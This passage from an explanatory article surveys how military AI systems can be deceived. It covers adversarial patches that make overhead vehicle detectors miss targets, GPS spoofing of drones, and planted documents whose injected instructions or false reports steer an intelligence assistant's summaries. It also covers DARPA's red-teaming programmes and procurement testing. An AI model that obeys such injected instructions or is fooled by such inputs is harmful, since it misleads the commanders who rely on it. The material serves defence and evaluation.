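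Secrecy limits outside testing. Gray Swan could invite hundreds of strangers to attack commercial AI agents, but an army can't do this with a targeting system, so fewer people look for its flaws. Secrecy also makes it harder for the enemy to practise attacking the system, at least until they capture one.

Armed forces increasingly depend on commercial models, whose training data they can't fully trace. Esti Peshin, a former head of the cyber division at Israel Aerospace Industries, argues in The Jerusalem Post that armed forces that adopt commercial technology also take on its vulnerabilities. Its developers designed it for performance and scale, not for a battlefield.

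### What a closed network protects

Military networks often have no connection to the internet, so a stranger can't send queries to the model. An injection that tells an assistant to send a secret file to an outside server also fails, because there is no route to the server.

An injected instruction to leave an enemy brigade out of the assistant's summary can still work, because all the damage happens inside the network. The attacker only has to get the document in, and someone inside may do that for them. Finch writes in *Securing Artificial Intelligence is Vital to New Command, Control Network* that models on classified networks sometimes benefit from data that comes from untrusted ones. Finch, who works for Everfox, recommends cross-domain security products, which check data as it passes between networks. These checks can remove malicious code from a file, but they can't do much about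 false statements in its text.

A closed network also doesn't protect a camera, since the enemy chooses what to put in front of it. Peshin thinks most military systems are no longer closed anyway, because modern ones rely on software updates, remote connections and shared data.

### Decoys and camouflage

Decoys fool people as well as models. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of an American rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. A cruise missile costs far more than a wooden copy, so the decoys are worth building even if most of them fail.

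Models can also be fooled by things that wouldn't fool a person. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of its parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Moore gave no success rates, but an adversary can try this without access to a model's weights.

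Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a robot from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that engineers trained to detect approaching people. The engineers spent six days training it on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. This is an official's anecdote, not a published experiment, but it fits with *White paper* (2026), on bringing civilian research into defence, which argues that a test under normal conditions provides no evidence of how a model behaves once an adversary is present.

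### Printed patches on vehicles

A printed patch is a kind of camouflage. The attacker uses a model's gradients to compute a pattern that makes a detector miss a vehicle or report one that isn't there, then prints the pattern and puts it on or near the vehicle. Most published results come from adding the pattern to photographs digitally.

Four studies also tried printed patches on or near vehicles seen from above. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) drove a Jeep around a desert property in California and filmed it from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. They put patches up to 1.2 metres square on its roof and along its route. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes three cars filmed from about 40 and 60 metres,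 with patches on their roofs or on the ground around them. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) used patches on car roofs to test a defence. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) photographed decals on two die-cast model vehicles, from distances equivalent to about 12 to 49 metres at full size.

| Study | Digital patches | Printed patches |
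|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | One detector's accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.00 (0.27 with a random patch) | No frame found in which they worked |
| Woo and Lee | Detector's score fell by 73% with a roof patch and 86% with patches around the car | Score fell to 20–75% of normal with a roof patch, and to 43% and 75% with patches around the car |
| Wang and colleagues, undefended detector | Average score fell from 0.83 to 0.14 | Average score fell from 0.83 to 0.01 |
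| Shrestha and colleagues | 12.1% success from nearly overhead | 0 successes in 21 attempts |

Distance probably explains much of the disagreement. A patch's width in pixels is its real width divided by the width of ground that one pixel covers. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a two-metre decal was about 36 pixels wide. At twice the height it would be 18 pixels wide, and the camera would blur away more of the pattern. In a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels, the patch on the Jeep would be four pixels wide. In one set of simulated attacks, success fell from 69.1 per cent at 19 to 30 metres to 3.6 per cent at 50 to 63 metres.

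A difference in scale also made the desert test hard on the attacker. One patch covered the equivalent of 48 metres of ground in the satellite pictures used to design it, about forty times its printed width. Hartnett and colleagues found in a digital test that shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size could remove its effect entirely, and they had trained only one of their patches to tolerate changes of size. Close-up phone pictures of the printed patches still produced false detections, so the printing itself seems to have worked. Hartnett and colleagues concluded that patches do not seriously threaten overhead detectors, which was reasonable for the attacks they tried but now looks too broad.

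The two successes may also come from the same field tests, since Woo and Lee's table of physical results cites an earlier publication, and Wang and colleagues took their attack and their street images from earlier work. In Woo and Lee's results, the attacker knew the detector's weights, as an enemy with a captured drone might. The placement around the car did best on the computer but did worse outdoors, perhaps because small errors in position matter more there than for a roof patch, which moves with the car.

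Getting no successes in 21 attempts doesn't rule out the simulated success rate of 12.1 per cent. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²¹, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches 13.3 per cent. One printed decal did work, but it was closer than the simulated range, so Shrestha and colleagues left it out of the count. They also warn against treating small models, photographed indoors and on a driveway, as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors.

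Their most useful finding for a buyer may be that, against detectors, between half and nine-tenths of the attack's apparent success came from having any object of that size on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. A supplier who tests a defence without comparing against an ordinary object of the same size could easily misjudge it.

A patch can also reveal the vehicle it is meant to hide. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, found that patches were on average 24 per cent more detectable than the vehicles themselves, so a defender could train a second detector to look for patches. An attacker might respond with a less conspicuous pattern. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns with a fixed palette that look much more like existing military camouflage, but does not claim that they would hide anything in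 the physical world.

Wang and colleagues trained ARMOR, the defence they tested, on only 780 images from one street. During part of the training they blacked out everything except the cars, so that the model would learn less from the background, and they pasted random patches on the cars so that patches would affect it less. With a printed patch on the roof, ARMOR's average score was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for a detector with ordinary additional training. But the attacker had designed that patch against the undefended detector. In digital tests, the best attack designed against ARMOR itself cut its score to 0.48, just under the usual threshold of 0.50 for reporting a car. An army that expects to lose drones should plan around the lower score, because an enemy who captures one could design patches against the defended detector.

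### False position signals

An enemy can also feed a false signal to a sensor directly. Satellite navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate the civilian ones. In 2012 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin imitated them to deceive a small helicopter drone, with permission, from about 600 metres away. The false signals made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot made it descend. No learned model was at fault, and even a better model would have made the same mistake if it had relied on the same signal.

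Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate, though an enemy can still jam them. A drone can also check its position against its own motion sensors, but these drift. If an accelerometer has a constant error *b*, the error in position after time *t* is ½*bt*². With *b* = 0.01 metres per second squared, that is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The drone can detect a sudden jump in its reported position, but it gets steadily worse at detecting a gradual shift unless it can correct its estimate by recognising landmarks with a camera. The enemy may then try to deceive the camera too.

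### DARPA's programmes, from GARD to SABER

DARPA began its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program around 2020. DARPA's *GARD* page describes attacks that needed less and less knowledge of the target and kept beating the defences. According to budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), existing defences were brittle because their developers had focused on individual attacks and tested the defences poorly.

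GARD's clearest product was Armory, a testbed where researchers can run their defences against known attacks and then change the scenario to see whether the results hold (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library that GARD helped to develop and that Hartnett and colleagues used to make their desert patches. In March 2024, as GARD was winding down, Matt Turek of DARPA said the agency had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. He described the kind of attack the tools were meant to stop, a sticker that might make a model classify a tank as a school bus, and called GARD's defences state of the art. His assessment is little evidence of how well the defences would work against an enemy who had studied them.

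DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), was a response to that gap. DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore remain "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers usually control the data and know the model. Their results may therefore not predict what happens in combat. The danger could be smaller than laboratory work suggests, but it could also be larger, because a real enemy can combine an adversarial patch with jamming and a network intrusion.

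SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model. SABER's red team can also attack the sensors, the data links and the surroundings. After four months of planning, SABER has nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, about as long with drones, and a short final stage to write up the methods.

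It is too early for results, and DARPA doesn't appear to have published any. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract and Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million one in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract that includes field tests. If the 24 months began in February, the drone exercises would end around December 2027. Some of the systems SABER is meant to assess could be in service by then.

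SABER also excludes language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). That limit is sensible for a small programme about vehicles, but the Pentagon is now giving language models to far more people than will ever operate a robot truck.

### Planted documents

The email assistant could, if necessary, read only mail from people its owner trusts. An intelligence analyst's assistant can't work that way. Much of its material is captured papers, intercepted messages and social media posts, which the analyst wants because the enemy wrote them.

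Armies planted documents long before language models existed. In 1943 British intelligence put false letters on a corpse and let it drift ashore in Spain, to persuade Germany that the Allies would land in Greece and Sardinia rather than Sicily. A planted document today might contain an instruction for the model or only false information, which Choi and colleagues found much harder to stop. FDD points out that an attacker doesn't need access to government systems to plant one, because agencies routinely take in public submissions and contractors' documents. It compares the method to "reflexive control", a Cold War Russian technique of getting opponents to act against their own interests while believing they are serving them.

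One author can also write many documents that seem to confirm each other. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a brigade has moved, and each report of a move is three times as likely if the brigade has moved as if it has not. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, which raises the probability to about 98 per cent. If one person wrote all five, they count as a single report and the probability is only about 43 per cent. A model may count five differently worded reports as independent even when they have a common origin.

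Ordinary code should therefore record where each document came from, and the assistant should show the analyst how many separate origins support a claim. This won't catch an enemy who controls several apparently unrelated sources. The records also have to be kept when documents are summarised, because FDD warns that agents can cite a poisoned source and recirculate it, making it look like new evidence.

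False facts are more dangerous when the same system helps to plan attacks. The Pentagon's Agent Network project, for example, covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). FDD recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy its task needs. An agent that reads captured documents could suggest a target, but it shouldn't be able to edit the list of hospitals and other protected sites. Separate software should check every proposed target against that list. An officer who approves a strike should see the original evidence as well as the summary.

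There is no well-documented public case of an enemy steering a military language model this way, though neither side would have much reason to announce one. The best evidence that it could work still comes from civilian agents.

### The dispute over pace

Agent Network comes from the AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. It was one of three memoranda that, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), set a "wartime-speed" agenda for AI. The strategy, Department of War (2026), tells military leaders to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is about whether a model does what its operators intend, so the sentence isn't directly about an enemy deceiving it. Other parts of the memo have more to do with security:

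- The department should have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and this must be a primary criterion when it buys models.
- Test and evaluation, certification and authorisations to operate, which are the department's security approvals, appear in a list of areas where leaders must remove "blockers".
- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute.

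The memo calls for "rapid and secure" development of agents for office work, and for data sharing to follow security guidelines. But its public text doesn't discuss enemies deceiving models, and its measures of success are mostly about speed, use and effect on missions.

The best argument for speed is that waiting also gets people killed. Suppose 1,000 drones a month attack an army whose existing defences stop 60 per cent of them. A new AI system would stop 90 per cent, but testing it properly takes six months. If the army waits, 2,400 drones get through in that time. Suppose instead that it deploys the system at once, and the enemy finds a trick that cuts the system's success rate to 20 per cent for a month before engineers fix it. Then only 1,300 drones get through over the same six months. The army also learns from actual use about a trick that testing might have missed.

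The critics can answer that an intelligent enemy would save the trick for the night of a major offensive instead of using it in an ordinary month. If it sent 5,000 drones at once, the deceived system would let through 4,000, twice as many as the old defences, when the army most needed to stop them. FDD argues that Chinese doctrine calls for degrading an opponent's decision-making systems before a war begins, and cites BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Chinese state hackers kept hidden in widely used infrastructure for a long time. BRICKSTORM is good evidence that these hackers are patient, but it isn't evidence that China can plant backdoors in models, because it was in conventional software.

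On this view, an agent with known gaps gives the enemy what FDD calls "a significant and unnecessary advantage". Peshin similarly argues against deploying military AI without adequate security and verification, but insists that this is not an argument against military AI itself. The two sides of the debate disagree less than their language suggests, since both want armed forces to adopt AI and differ mainly on which checks should come first.

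The case for speed seems strongest for equipment that meets the enemy every day, such as drone defences in an active war, where failures show up quickly and crews can go back to the old method. It is much weaker for a system that won't face a serious enemy until a war starts, because peacetime use reveals few of the flaws that an enemy is saving for the war. The 30-day target also leaves testers little time to find out whether a new model is less resistant than its predecessor, as Mythos 5.1 and the GPT-6.2 models were.

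### What the rules require

Congress put AI security into the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI, covering threats such as prompt injection, tampering with models and data leaks. Section 1513 ordered a security framework for companies that supply AI to the department, with a progress report due to Congress by the same date. Contractors will have to follow the framework once it is in the department's procurement rules and their own contracts. Because these duties come from statute, the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them.

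The Pentagon's own guidance is easier to set aside. Its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) helps officials apply the department's existing security approval process to AI systems. That process draws on the same NIST controls that civilian agencies use, and the memo calls for faster approvals.

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 deals with deception more directly. It requires testing to show that autonomous weapons will work in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies who take countermeasures, and it lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or request input from its operator. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive is department policy, not statute, so the board could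 apparently waive parts of it. It also covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that summarises intelligence, even if a commander orders a strike because of its summary.

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936 Part 1, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. *Measuring Security*, a discussion tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, reminds project teams that they must still carry out the ethical risk assessment and other processes in JSP 936. It advises making security proportionate to the risk without impeding the system's function, and ensuring that the system can keep working or recover quickly after a breach. This advice is sound, but it leaves the buyer to decide how many successful deceptions are acceptable.

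### What a military buyer should demand

The civilian stages of secure development still apply. A military buyer should add a team that tries to defeat the system and answers to neither the supplier nor the office running the purchase, since both want the system to pass. The team should get what a capable enemy could get, including a "captured" unit, the model weights stored on it, and several weeks to study them. It should then be free to attack by whichever route is easiest, such as the camera, the navigation signal, the data link or a planted document.

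*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends government-funded exercises in which such teams try to compromise AI systems at the leading developers. The exercises would follow the example of Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on American infrastructure and military networks. Suitable people are hard to find because teams that are good at breaking into networks usually know little about attacking models, and vice versa. *AI Integrity* also acknowledges uncertainty about how to test for poisoning of a model's original training data. Buyers may have to guard against such poisoning by limiting what the model can do.

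The buyer should set the number of trials in the contract. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a particular deception works less than 5 per cent of the time, the team needs 59 trials in which it never works (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049). Some trials should use full-size vehicles outdoors, viewed from the heights and angles expected in service, with an ordinary object of the same size as a control. The result covers only the deceptions the team tried, so the buyer should also pay for time to invent new ones.

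Testing has to keep up with new models. If one arrives every few months and the department wants it within 30 days, the buyer can run a large set of old attacks automatically overnight and have the opposing team concentrate on the systems that could do the most harm. The old model should stay in service until the new one passes. The memo's demand for modular systems, whose parts the department can replace without the original contractor, should help because it also makes it easier to return to the old model. Buyers should insist on the right to share their findings with other services and allies who use the same model.

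The system also needs a safe way to operate when someone is deceiving it. Disagreement between its sensors is a common warning sign, but the right response depends on what the system is for. If a weapon fires only when its camera and radar both identify a target, an enemy has to fool both to make it attack a decoy, but only one to hide a tank. If either sensor is enough, the reverse is true. For a weapon that attacks on its own, wrongly holding fire is usually better than wrongly firing. A ship under missile attack can't hold fire, so its crew needs a simpler defence that works without the suspect model.

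An enemy who learns what triggers the safe mode may trigger it on purpose. A supply truck that stops whenever its cameras and navigation disagree is safe on a test range, but on a road under fire it blocks the convoy behind it. The opposing team should therefore attack the safe mode as well, and crews should practise in it often enough to be able to fight that way for a week.
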